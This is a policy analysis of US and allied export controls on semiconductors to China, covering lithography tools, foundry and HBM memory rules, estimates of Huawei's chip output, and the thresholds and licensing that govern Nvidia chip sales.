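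China is further behind in lithography, though it made progress in 2026. The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* reported in July that a state-backed Shanghai company, which Reuters named as Shanghai Aishengna, had started making immersion DUV machines. The company reportedly planned to make about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027, compared with roughly 130 a year from ASML. Neither the company nor its customers had confirmed the reports by August, and no one had published figures for the machine's speed or accuracy. Many of the machine's critical parts come from Japan, and late deliveries have limited production.

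The EUV effort is much less advanced. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team including former ASML engineers had completed a prototype in Shenzhen early that year. The prototype produced EUV light but had not made a working chip. The team had used parts from old ASML machines and restricted components from Nikon and Canon, and had struggled to match Zeiss's optics. The government wanted working chips from the prototype by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

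In October 2026 the Chinese start-up Langdao Silex showed an EUV light source that it said was 90% Chinese-made. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) reports that mass production is three to five years away. The light source produces 15 watts, 6% of the 250 watts that ASML was using in volume production in 2018. A weaker source takes longer to expose each wafer. A group at the Harbin Institute of Technology has reached about 100 watts, but a complete machine also needs mirrors and a stage that moves the wafer with extreme precision.

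Forecasts differ partly because forecasters define success differently. AI Futures Project and The Substrate ask when China will make chips commercially with its own EUV machines. They judge the Shenzhen prototype roughly equal to ASML's demonstration machines of 2006 or 2008. TSMC began commercial 5-nanometre production with EUV in 2020, 12 to 14 years later, so the same pace would bring China to commercial production between 2037 and 2039. The same method gives 2033 to 2036 for Chinese DUV machines that can make 7-nanometre chips at scale.

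ASML's history is only one example, and China has advantages that ASML lacked. Its engineers know which approach worked, they can study existing machines, and the state will pay for years of losses. But ASML worked with the world's best chipmakers and suppliers. If Aishengna's machines perform as reported, the DUV forecast looks several years too slow. The EUV forecast seems safer, because ASML needed 18 years to go from its first prototype to commercial chips. The MATCH Act would expire after five years, so Congress would probably have to renew it long before China had a commercial EUV machine.

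### Where the controls are weakest

Controls meant to stop China's own toolmakers are weakest on parts, because a ban on complete machines does not prevent a Chinese company from buying a lens, a laser or a second-hand ASML component through an intermediary. Controls on Japanese parts could delay Aishengna's machines now, but would have less effect once the company had found Chinese suppliers.

The installed DUV machines matter more for chip production over the next few years. Export rules cannot remove the 340 machines from China, but allied companies still keep them running. If the aim is to limit output soon, it is therefore worth closing the gap between American and allied rules on servicing. A joint policy would work better than an American order that the Dutch government was trying to defeat, because enforcement would require help from Dutch officials.

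The best test of whether controls on DUV tools still matter would be a year of production at SMIC on Chinese lithography machines, with data on speed, yield and the origin of the parts. If a factory could make 7-nanometre chips on machines with Chinese light sources and optics, at close to the yields it gets from ASML's machines, the controls would have little remaining effect. If Aishengna delivered far fewer than 20 machines in 2027, or factories used them only for simpler layers, the controls would remain useful for years. Higher output from SMIC's ASML machines would not settle the question, because SMIC might just be making better use of tools it bought before the rules tightened.

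## Foundries, memory and packaging

China's supply of AI chips depends on foreign components as well as on what SMIC can make with its DUV machines. Huawei, the leading Chinese designer, has used logic dies made by TSMC and memory from South Korea, some of it bought before the US restricted sales. Estimates of how many AI chips Huawei produced in 2025 range from under 200,000 to about 800,000.

### From wafers to finished chips

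An AI chip needs both logic dies and memory, so whichever runs out first limits production:

finished chips = smaller of (good logic dies ÷ dies per chip) and (memory stacks ÷ stacks per chip) × packaging yield

Huawei's Ascend 910C, its best AI chip in 2025, has two logic dies and eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Suppose Huawei had a million good dies and 2.4 million stacks. The dies would be enough for 500,000 chips but the memory for only 300,000, so making more dies would not increase output. Huawei would also lose some chips in packaging. Industry sources told CSIS in early 2025 that the packaging yield, the share of chips that still work after the packager has joined the parts, was roughly 75%. At that yield, Huawei would finish 225,000 chips.

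The number of good dies depends on how many fit on a wafer and how many of those work. Chipmakers use round wafers 300 millimetres across, and the H100's logic die has an area of 814 mm². Dividing one area by the other gives about 87 dies, but rectangles do not fit neatly into a circle. A standard approximation subtracts the dies lost at the edge, where d is the wafer's diameter and A is the die's area:

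dies per wafer ≈ πd² ÷ 4A − πd ÷ √(2A) = 86.8 − 23.4 ≈ 63

| Yield | Good dies per wafer | Good dies a year from 10,000 wafers a month |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 13 | 1.5 million |
| 40% | 25 | 3 million |
| 80% | 50 | 6 million |

The Financial Times reported in February 2025 that Huawei's yield had risen from about 20% to nearly 40% in a year. The Hindustan Times later cited an estimate of 40% for advanced Chinese chips, which suggests little change since then. Factories elsewhere achieve closer to 80%. All these figures come from unnamed insiders or industry estimates.

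Yields for different chips are also hard to compare, because a larger die is more likely to contain a defect. If defects fall at random, a factory that gets a 40% yield on an 814 mm² die would get about 63% on a die half that size (the square root of 0.4). A good yield on phone processors is therefore weak evidence that the factory would get a good yield on larger AI chips. Designers can also switch off a faulty part of a die and sell the rest as a slower chip, which raises the yield without improving the factory.

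### The TSMC dies that reached Huawei

In 2020, BIS barred TSMC from making advanced chips for Huawei without a licence. In October 2024, the Canadian research firm TechInsights took apart Huawei's Ascend 910B, the predecessor of the 910C, and found a logic die made by TSMC. TSMC had by then stopped shipping to Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer with links to the Bitcoin hardware company Bitmain, because a chip Sophgo had ordered matched the one in Huawei's processor. Sophgo denied doing any business with Huawei. In November, BIS told TSMC to stop supplying Chinese customers with AI chips made at 7 nanometres or below, and in January 2025 it put Sophgo on the Entity List.

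Huawei appears to have obtained millions of dies this way. Gregory Allen of CSIS wrote in March 2025 that government sources had put the number at more than two million, and Lennart Heim, then at RAND, estimated nearly three million. Two to three million dies would be enough for 1 to 1.5 million Ascend 910Cs, before packaging losses. SMIC would have needed about 80,000 to 120,000 wafers to make that many H100-sized dies at a 40% yield. Huawei's dies are somewhat smaller, so they would have required fewer wafers.

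TSMC knew which chips it was making for Sophgo but not who would use them. A foundry sees a customer's name and a design, and Sophgo was a real company with a plausible reason to order AI chips. In 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had told foundries to investigate orders for products with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), but this warning sign was easy to avoid. BIS later explained that chips with fewer transistors could still exceed the performance limit in the export controls. A customer could also order a die with just under 50 billion transistors and have another company package it into a more powerful product. Some contracts prevented foundries from analysing their customers' design files.

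### The foundry rule of January 2025

BIS responded by reversing the burden of proof. Since 31 January 2025, foundries and packagers have had to presume that any logic chip made at 16 or 14 nanometres or below is a controlled data-centre chip. The same presumption applies to chips with non-planar transistors, which rise above the silicon surface instead of lying flat. The rule gave three ways to overcome it:

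- BIS has approved the chip's designer, or the designer counts as "authorised".
- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, and attests that it has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
- A packaging company approved by BIS makes the same attestation.

For chips without HBM, the transistor limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029.

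The first list of approved designers had 33 companies, including Nvidia, Apple and Taiwan's MediaTek. Designers with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China cannot join it, because BIS fears they would come under pressure to give foundries false information. Companies based in Taiwan and in countries that the US groups with its close partners could qualify as authorised instead if they supplied information for their foundry to report to BIS every quarter. Since 13 April 2026 they have also had to apply for approval, and their authorised status lasts only 180 days from the application.

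The foundry must ask these designers about their ownership and the other parties to the order. Warning signs include a buyer who seems to be overpaying or a freight company listed as the final destination.

BIS based the presumption on things that manufacturers can check. A foundry knows which process it is using and how large each die is. It estimates the number of transistors by multiplying each die's area by the process's maximum transistor density, then adding up all the dies in the package. TSMC's 7-nanometre process fits about 91 million transistors into a square millimetre, so 30 billion transistors correspond to about 330 mm² of silicon. A die the size of the H100's would far exceed the limit, whatever speed the customer claimed for it.

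This would have made the Sophgo order much harder to place, but smaller chips could still get through. A Chinese company could order 7-nanometre chips with fewer than 30 billion transistors each, connect many of them in a server, and still benefit from TSMC's better yields.

### The changes of November 2026

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) stopped designers in many countries, including China, from relying on a manufacturer's transistor count. According to the National Law Review, the change applies if the designer is located, or its ultimate parent is headquartered, in Country Groups D:1, D:4 or D:5, or in one of the five countries, including Singapore, that the same rule added to the licence requirement. The change therefore affects a Chinese-owned designer in Germany and a German-owned one in Singapore.

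| Designer | Ways out under the 2025 rule | Ways out since 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Approved company, such as Nvidia | Approval | Approval |
| Unapproved Taiwanese company with no restricted parent | Authorisation or transistor count | Authorisation or transistor count |
| Unapproved Israeli or Singaporean company | Transistor count | None without approval or a licence |
| Chinese company | Transistor count | None without a licence |

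TSMC responded by stopping affected Chinese orders at 16 nanometres and below unless the customer had a US licence, according to a Reuters report based on unnamed sources (The Straits Times, *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs*, 2026). Chinese designers could generally still use TSMC's older 28- and 40-nanometre processes, but not with HBM or advanced packaging. TSMC also began checking shareholders, packaging companies and shipping routes more closely, including for orders through subsidiaries in Europe or Japan.

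One of Reuters' sources said some Chinese AI chip designers had been using TSMC's 7-nanometre process until the November rule took effect. Reuters could not verify how the designers had arranged this. If the source is right, estimates of Chinese output based only on SMIC have missed some chips, and the rule will reduce China's supply more than those estimates imply.

The rule affects Israel, a close American ally, because Israel is in Country Group D:4. Holland & Knight warns that Israeli designers of advanced chips cannot qualify as authorised and will face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them. Nvidia and Intel have large design teams in Israel and are on the approved list, so the burden probably falls mainly on independent Israeli companies. They can apply for approval, but a start-up waiting for its first chips may be unable to wait through a long review.

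The presumption also covers many chips unrelated to data centres, because phone, television and car chips have used 16- and 14-nanometre processes for about ten years. *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers* (Morales, 2026) relays a Nikkei Asia report that TSMC had also held shipments to some designers outside China while it checked them. A source quoted in *TSMC Reportedly Holds Shipments Under New BIS Chip Rule* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) expected delays for many start-ups in Asia.

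Some of this disruption may ease as companies gather documents and apply for approval. BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes a 30-day grace period for certain shipments already in transit. But BIS could have avoided much of the disruption by keeping the transistor-count option for Israeli companies, which are much less likely than Chinese companies to be buying for Huawei.

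### The control on memory

None of these foundry rules stops SMIC from making logic dies for Huawei, but the control on HBM might limit what Huawei can do with the dies. BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) requires a licence to send HBM to China, including HBM that Samsung and SK hynix make in South Korea with American technology. The control covers stacks that transfer more than 2 gigabytes a second per square millimetre, a threshold low enough to include all the HBM in production at the time.

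BIS published its control on high-bandwidth memory on 2 December 2024 but did not require exporters to comply until 31 December, so Chinese buyers, who were already stockpiling, had four more weeks to place orders. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, estimated in April 2025 that Huawei had accumulated about 13 million stacks, mostly from Samsung. At eight stacks per chip, that is enough for about 1.6 million Ascend 910Cs, or two years of production at 800,000 a year.

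Memory may limit production of Huawei's AI chips more than logic does, because SMIC seems to have more advanced capacity than the chips require. SemiAnalysis forecast in September 2025 that SMIC would have capacity for about 45,000 advanced wafers a month by the end of that year and 60,000 in 2026. CSIS had earlier reported a goal of 50,000 wafers a month at 7 nanometres by the end of 2025. At a 40% yield, 45,000 wafers a month would produce more than 13 million good H100-sized dies a year. Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned at most 1.6 million Ascend dies for 2026. SMIC could make that many from about 5,300 wafers a month at the same yield, or 10,600 at a 20% yield.

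Phone processors and other chips take up much of SMIC's capacity, and the capacity figures could be too high. But even if SMIC had only half as many wafers as SemiAnalysis forecast, it could apparently make more AI dies than Huawei planned to use. Any of three things would explain the difference: a memory shortage, a much lower yield, or a decision to give phones priority.

Recent prices also suggest that memory is scarce. Chinese AI chips cost 20% to 50% more in September 2026 than two months earlier, according to CNews' *Китай в полтора раза поднял цены на чипы для ИИ* (2026), which relayed a Reuters report that attributed the increase to the cost of HBM. Huawei was asking more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000) for its Ascend 950DT card, compared with just over 80,000 yuan for the 950PR. Huawei says both use the same logic die, and the DT's main advantage is faster, larger memory. Some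 of the price gap presumably reflects what customers are willing to pay, but the gap would be hard to explain if good memory were plentiful.

Designers can use less memory per chip, or a slower kind, as Huawei does in the cheaper 950PR. That chip can still do useful work on tasks that need a lot of calculation but little data movement. The number of stacks per chip in the formula is therefore partly Huawei's choice, though a chip with less memory is worse at running large models.

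### How far CXMT has come

*China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reports that no Chinese company, including the DRAM maker CXMT, was making HBM in volume in November 2026. A newer generation, HBM3E, was reportedly in risk production, meaning that the factory was running early batches before the process was proven reliable. SemiAnalysis's forecast that CXMT would make about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 Ascend 910Cs, now looks too high.

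CXMT's main difficulty is probably stacking the memory, not finding enough wafers. An HBM stack holds eight or more thin DRAM dies, connected by thousands of vertical wires through the silicon, and one bad layer can ruin the whole stack. If each layer succeeds 99% of the time, 92% of eight-layer stacks will work. At 95% per layer, 66% of eight-layer stacks and 54% of twelve-layer stacks will work.

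If CXMT solved this problem, it could supply Huawei with a modest share of its factories. About 580 HBM dies of 110 mm² each fit on a wafer, enough for 72 eight-layer stacks before defects. At an overall yield of 50%, 10,000 wafers a month would produce about 4.3 million stacks a year, enough for about 540,000 Ascend 910Cs. Those wafers would be less than 2% of CXMT's planned capacity.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has tried to slow CXMT by controlling the tools it can buy. BIS's earlier definition of advanced DRAM was too narrow because it used figures from an industry roadmap that did not match what factories were making. In January 2025 BIS lowered the density threshold from 0.288 to 0.20 gigabits per square millimetre and added any DRAM die with more than 3,000 vertical connections, a feature of HBM. This extended the controls to factories that the earlier definition had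 missed, but CXMT could keep the tools it already had.

Huawei says it designed the memory in the Ascend 950 series, but it has not said who makes it. The maker could be CXMT or a less well-known Chinese company, or several companies could be doing different steps. Huawei could also be packaging foreign DRAM dies under its own name. How long the supply will last depends on which of these is true.

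### Huawei's output compared with Nvidia's

Forecasts of Huawei's 2025 production used different methods and sometimes counted different things. The table converts them to H100 equivalents by dividing total processing performance (TPP) by the H100's 15,832. An Ascend 910C has a TPP of about 12,500, or 0.79 of an H100. The 910B has one logic die instead of two and counts as half a 910C.

| Forecast for 2025 | Ascend chips | Basis | H100 equivalents |
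|---|---|---|---|
| BIS head Jeffrey Kessler, June 2025 | At most 200,000 | Government assessment, method unpublished | At most 160,000 |
| Financial Times, February 2025 | 100,000 910Cs and 300,000 910Bs | Sources familiar with Huawei's plans | 200,000 |
| Bloomberg, September 2025 | About 300,000 910Cs, other models not included | Sources familiar with Huawei's plans | 240,000 |
| SemiAnalysis, September 2025 | About 800,000 | Model of the supply chain, including stockpiles | At most 630,000 |

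Kessler referred to Huawei's production capacity, whereas SemiAnalysis counted chips that Huawei could assemble from TSMC dies and foreign memory already in stock. This difference could explain much of the gap. TechInsights found TSMC dies and older Samsung and SK hynix memory in 910Cs it examined in 2025, so at least some of that year's output depended on foreign parts. The high forecast may be right about how many chips Huawei sold but still greatly overstate how many China could make by itself.

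Nvidia's output was much larger than Huawei's on any of these estimates. Huang said in October 2025 that Nvidia had shipped six million Blackwell GPUs in four quarters. He counted each package's two logic dies as separate GPUs, so this was about three million packages. At a TPP of about 36,000 each, those packages equal 6.8 million H100s. Huawei's 2025 output was therefore about 2% to 9% of Nvidia's, excluding the older chips Nvidia was still selling.

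Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make 600,000 910Cs and up to 1.6 million dies across the Ascend line in 2026. If all those dies performed as well as those in the 910C, they would equal about 630,000 H100s. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations estimated in late 2025 that Huawei would produce 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026, down from 5% in 2025, because Nvidia was growing faster. Neither forecast included other Chinese designers such as Cambricon.

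Later evidence is mostly about demand. DeepSeek planned to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs in Inner Mongolia, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia*. Huawei rates the 950 at a quadrillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives a TPP of 8,000, so 160,000 of them would have the processing power of about 81,000 H100s. A 950 has less processing power than a 910C, so Huawei could ship more chips in 2026 without supplying more computing power.

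*Chip AI Ascend của Huawei vượt qua Nvidia tại Trung Quốc* reports that Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, claimed in the autumn of 2026, without giving figures, that Ascend chips were outselling Nvidia's in China. He also said Huawei could not meet domestic demand and had no plans for large exports. Analysts cited in Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* expect Chinese companies to take nearly the whole Chinese market. Xu's sales claim and the analysts' forecast could both be right even if Chinese production were small, because Washington and Beijing have kept most of Nvidia's best chips out of China.

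### Weak points and missing figures

The memory control is weakest when HBM is shipped inside another product. BIS controls stacks sold on their own, but treats a stack packaged with a processor as part of that processor. In 2025, SemiAnalysis described a scheme in which companies attached HBM to a cheap logic die with weak solder so that buyers in China could remove the memory and reuse it. Chinese companies have also bought HBM from SK hynix, Samsung and Micron through grey-market dealers since the control began, according to a source cited by CNews. Memory makers could help by tracing large orders to the finished product, since a designer buying thousands of stacks should be able to show the chips that contain them.

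The foundry rule is now strict about Chinese customers, but foundries still have to find out which customers are Chinese. Huawei could look for a front company in Taiwan or Europe with no visible Chinese parent. To pass as authorised, the company would have to apply to BIS and answer questions about its owners, which is riskier than misdescribing a chip to TSMC. A small order might succeed, but an order for millions of dies would be much harder to explain, particularly from a company with no known customers.

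Controls on foreign packagers do less to limit China's domestic production. China has large packaging companies of its own, such as JCET, and they can package a chip with a SMIC die and Chinese memory without it leaving the country. If Chinese packagers are still losing a quarter of the Ascend 910Cs, better technique could increase output by up to a third without any more dies or memory.

Reliable monthly figures would resolve most of the disagreement about China's output: how many SMIC wafers go to AI chips, how many good dies each wafer yields, how much foreign HBM remains in stock, and how many working HBM stacks Chinese factories make. The companies are unlikely to publish them. Taking apart Ascend 950DTs bought at different times would be a practical substitute, because markings and circuit patterns can identify who made the memory and sometimes when. If the newest cards still contained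 Korean DRAM from 2024, Huawei would be using up a stock it cannot easily replace. If they contained recent Chinese HBM and Huawei was delivering hundreds of thousands of them, the memory control would have lost most of its effect.

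## Which finished chips may be sold

Chinese factories can supply only a small part of the AI chips that Chinese companies want, so the limits on which American chips those companies can buy matter a great deal. BIS has based these limits on different combinations of a chip's speed, size, memory and links to other chips. Nvidia has twice designed new chips for China that fell just below the limits.

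### Link speed and the A800

In October 2022 BIS required a licence only for chips that both scored at least 4,800 on the performance measure now called TPP and had connections to other chips that could carry at least 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's A100, then its main data-centre chip, met both thresholds.

Link speed matters because developers train large models on thousands of chips that constantly exchange results. The rule covered only chips that met both its thresholds, one for processing speed and one for link speed. Nvidia therefore kept the A100's full processing speed, cut its links to 400 gigabytes a second, and sold the result in China as the A800. It later did the same with the H100 and called that version the H800.

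Slower links delay training, though engineers can avoid much of the delay by having chips calculate while data is in transit. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. The 2022 rule therefore made training somewhat less efficient for Chinese developers and took extra engineering time, but it left them with chips as fast as those available to American developers for calculations that need little communication between chips.

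### Performance density and the H20

In October 2023 BIS dropped link speed and controlled any data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more, which covered the A800 and H800. It also added a second measure:

performance density = TPP ÷ area of the logic dies in square millimetres

Only silicon with non-planar transistors counts towards the area. The H100 has a density of 19.4 (15,832 ÷ 814).

The density limits stop a vendor from avoiding the TPP limit by cutting a fast chip into smaller ones. A quarter of an H100 would have a TPP of 3,958, below the limit of 4,800, but its density would still be 19.4. BIS limits density for chips with a TPP as low as 1,600, so a vendor would have to cut the H100 into ten pieces, each with a TPP of 1,583, to avoid the density limits.

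| TPP | Performance density | Requirement for China from October 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | Licence, with a presumption of denial |
| 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | Licence, with a presumption of denial |
| 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 | Notice to BIS before export |
| 1,600 to 4,800 | 3.2 to 5.92 | Notice to BIS before export |

Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, performs 296 trillion 8-bit operations a second. Its TPP is 2,368 (296 × 8), 32 short of the 2,400 threshold. Nvidia used a die the same size as the H100's and disabled much of it, so the density is 2.9, below the limit of 3.2. The H20 therefore needed neither a licence nor a notice.

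| Chip | TPP | Performance density | Memory bandwidth, GB/s | Link speed, GB/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 2,000 | 600 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 2,000 | 400 |
| H100 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 3,350 | 900 |
| H800 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 3,350 | 400 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 4,000 | 900 |
| H200 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 4,800 | 900 |
| B200 (Blackwell) | 36,000 | about 22 | 8,000 | 1,800 |

The H20 has 15% of the H100's processing power but about a fifth more memory bandwidth, the rate at which the processor can read its memory. That makes it much better at running models than at training them.

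Suppose a model has 70 billion parameters (the numbers it learned in training), each stored in one byte. To produce one token (a word or part of a word), the chip must read all 70 billion bytes from memory, but it does only about two operations on each. An H20 takes 17.5 milliseconds to read them and less than half a millisecond to do the arithmetic. An H100 does the arithmetic far faster but takes 21 milliseconds to read the same bytes. A single user would therefore get about 57 tokens a second from the H20 and 48 from the H100.

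The H20's advantage disappears when a chip serves many users at once, because the chip can read the parameters once and use them for everyone. In this example, the H20 reaches the limit of its arithmetic at about 37 users, and the H100 overtakes it at about 44. Each user's conversation also takes up memory bandwidth, so in practice the H20 would stay ahead up to a larger number of users.

In training, a chip processes thousands of tokens each time it reads the parameters, so arithmetic takes most of the time, and a developer would need nearly seven H20s to match one H100. But developers now train reasoning models partly by having them attempt many problems, and the H20 is good at generating those attempts. A limit on TPP alone therefore does not cover a growing part of training or most of the work of serving users.

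Chinese companies spent more than $16 billion on the H20 in the first quarter of 2025, according to *Chinese tech giants boosted Nvidia GPU purchases by 4x to 6x* (Shilov, 2025). Nvidia's revenue from China and Hong Kong for the whole previous financial year was $17.1 billion. Some buyers were probably stocking up before an expected ban.

By late April, the H20 needed an export licence (Tomás, 2025, *AI Infra Insights*). BIS imposed this requirement by writing to the companies concerned and did not change the TPP thresholds. That summer, the Trump administration agreed to license the H20 and AMD's comparable MI308 in return for 15% of the revenue, but Beijing soon discouraged Chinese companies from buying the H20.

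### The H200 rule

The H200, which Trump cleared for sale to China in December 2025, has more than six times the H20's processing power. Under its January 2026 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security reviews licence applications for such chips case by case only if the exporter meets these conditions:

| Condition | What the exporter must show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s | Link speed and memory capacity have no ceiling |
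| Volume | Exports to China of at most 50% of US shipments of the same product | No limit on the total across products |
| American supply | No delay to US orders and no diversion of foundry capacity | Relies partly on the company's forecasts |
| Customers | No military users; a list of remote users from China and seven other places | The Chinese buyer does much of the checking |
| Testing | An independent US laboratory has tested a sample from each shipment | Confirms what the chip is, not where it goes |

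The ceilings are just above the specifications of AMD's MI325X, which has a TPP of about 20,900 and a memory bandwidth of 6,000 gigabytes a second. Blackwell chips far exceed both limits. The memory bandwidth limit fills the main gap in the 2023 thresholds.

The volume cap also discourages vendors from designing chips specially for China. If American customers have received a million H200s since the chip went on sale, Nvidia can export up to 500,000. A chip with no American customers would have an allowance of zero. The rule's preamble states the cap in units shipped and its binding text states it in total TPP, but the two are equivalent when an application covers a single model.

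The new policy applies only to exports from the United States to buyers in China and Macau. BIS still presumes denial if a Chinese company wants the same H200s for a data centre in Malaysia. Officials refused requests by ByteDance and Alibaba for more than 1.1 million accelerators in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, according to Head Topics' *US-Exportgenehmigungen* (2026).

Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), said in the announcement that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem" (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026). Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia's H200* (2026) reports that Gregory Meeks, the top Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, called the policy a strategic mistake. A supporter pointed to the ban on military users, but the ban would be hard to enforce once the chips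 were in China, because BIS would depend on the buyer to report who was using them.

The government chose to collect its 25% share of the proceeds as an import duty, according to Tom's Hardware's *US export control agency has lost nearly a fifth*. It can do this because the testing requirement means a chip made in Taiwan has to enter the United States before it can go to China. If an H200 were worth $30,000, the duty would be $7,500.

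The form of the payment matters because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* raises the question of whether the government has the authority to take a share of licensed chip sales. It also reports former officials' concern about trading national security decisions for revenue. An import duty may be easier to defend in court, but it gives the government the same financial interest in approving sales.

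### Approved but not shipped

By May 2026, BIS had approved the sale of about 880,000 chips to China, about a quarter of the 3.4 million that companies had asked to send there, according to The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and the carmaker BYD together accounted for 272,000 of the approved chips, including 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for BYD. All four are on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, though according to Head Topics, the Pentagon added three of them only after BIS had approved their orders.

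BIS appears to have capped how many chips each supplier may sell to each buyer. *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (Mathur, 2026) reports that Nvidia received approval to sell 75,000 chips each to Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, and AMD about the same number to ByteDance and Tencent. The ride-hailing company Didi got approval for 75,000 chips from AMD and nearly 25,000 from Nvidia, which seems like a lot for its own business. The cap doesn't require buyers to show that they need that many.

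The licensing records showed no shipments of these chips by 11 May. Tom's Hardware reports that BIS had lost nearly a fifth of its licensing staff and that the Iran war had occupied its senior officials since late February. Exporters also had to arrange testing and pay the duty. China's customs order against the H200 remained in force until the summer, so faster licensing in Washington would have made little difference before July.

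Kessler told Congress on 14 July that Chinese companies had bought some H200s but that there had been "very few shipments" compared with the licences, according to FDD's *Even Limited Sales of High-End Chips to Chinese Buyers* (2026). By November Nvidia had stopped shipping H200s to China. In its statement, Nvidia mentioned strict conditions and limited volumes but did not blame either government. It also had a commercial reason to stop, because customers elsewhere wanted newer chips and the Chinese government might reject any H200s it built for China.

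It is still unclear how many H200s reached China. RTTNews' *U.S. Approves 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026) describes Nvidia's $2.4 billion of Chinese revenue in its latest quarter as licensed sales. If all of it came from H200s at $30,000 each, that would be 80,000 chips, less than a tenth of the number approved. The actual number could be much lower, because the $2.4 billion may include other products.

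### The AI OVERWATCH Act

The AI OVERWATCH Act would write limits on chip sales into law. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in January 2026 would also let Congress block a licence by joint resolution, Roll Call reports. The president can veto such a resolution, so it would rarely stop a sale the president wanted. Representative Darrell Issa, a Republican, objected that Congress "is not a good regulator" and that its reviews could delay production.

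The U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), which Banks introduced in April, divides data-centre chips into two classes:

| Class | Which chips | Treatment for China |
|---|---|---|
| Covered | Those above the lower thresholds of 2023, or with memory bandwidth of at least 1,400 GB/s, link speed of at least 1,100 GB/s, or a sum of at least 1,700 GB/s | Licence, after at least 30 days' notice to Congress |
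| Restricted | TPP of at least 21,000; or TPP of at least 1,600 with a density of at least 21; or, for chips first marketed after 1 January 2026, those above the lower thresholds of 2023 | No licences |

An H200 would be a covered chip because its TPP and density fall below the limits for restricted chips and it went on sale before 2026. A Blackwell chip would be restricted. The H20 would also be covered because of its memory bandwidth.

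The date makes it much harder for vendors to redesign their products. If Nvidia now released a China-only chip with half the H200's speed, the chip would be restricted because of its TPP of 7,916, even though the faster H200 would remain eligible for a licence. Nvidia could still design something like the H20, but would need a licence to sell it.

The April bill would also cancel existing licences for covered chips. BIS would have to refuse new ones until 14 days after the administration sent Congress a strategy for winning the AI race. That would end the approvals for all 880,000 chips, at least temporarily.

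The ban on the most advanced chips lasts 18 months, according to a July 2026 press release from Senator Jim Banks's office, *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA*. That is closer to Eastland's "at least 18 months" than to the permanent ban that Lau and colleagues describe.

Both descriptions could be correct, judging by the April text. Its ban has no end date, but BIS could change the definition of a restricted chip 24 months after delivering the strategy, if a majority of an interagency committee agreed. Meeks likewise said the House version would stop Blackwell sales for at least two years. If the final bill keeps this structure with a shorter period, the ban would be permanent, but officials could remove Blackwell from it after 18 months. Until Congress publishes the final text, "at least 18 months" is the safer description.

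An 18-month ban would run until the middle of 2028, when Blackwell would be more than three years old. The administration could then argue for selling it as it did for the H200, on the grounds that Americans would have better chips.

The bill also covers Chinese companies' use of American chips in overseas data centres, under provisions that the White House added, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

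### Did sales slow Huawei or help Chinese developers?

White House officials had a high estimate of Huawei's strength when they approved sales of the H200. A letter from the House Select Committee on China (2025) cites reports that officials judged Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 system to be as good as Nvidia's NVL72 and expected Huawei to be able to make "a few million" Ascend 910Cs in 2026.

The comparison of systems is plausible, but it is weak evidence about supply. Huawei's CloudMatrix has a combined TPP of about 4.8 million, compared with about 2.6 million for an NVL72, but it uses more than five times as many chips (384 Ascend 910Cs, compared with 72 Blackwell chips). The production estimate looks much too high, since Bloomberg had reported that Huawei planned to make only 600,000 910Cs in 2026.

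Opponents of tighter controls point to Huawei's growth. Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), an opinion article by a former congressman, says Huawei shipped 572,000 accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier. The author voted in 1998 to put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers then developed satellites without American parts, and he expects chip controls to have a similar effect.

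The satellite case is a fair warning that customers may switch suppliers. But foreign satellite makers could expand without American help, whereas Huawei depends on scarce memory and on factories that cannot buy the best tools. The shipment figures also combine chips of different speeds. If all the earlier chips had been 910Cs and all the later ones 950s, a 90% rise in units would have meant only about 22% more processing power. US policy was also not the only cause of Huawei's growth in early 2026, because Beijing was keeping out H200s that BIS had approved.

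The H20 is a better test of whether sales hold Huawei back, because Chinese companies could buy it freely until April 2025, and Huawei kept expanding while they could. Huawei might have grown faster without the competition, but its supply of dies and memory already limited how many chips it could make. Large sales of American chips would therefore probably have added more to China's computing power than they took away by reducing Huawei's output.

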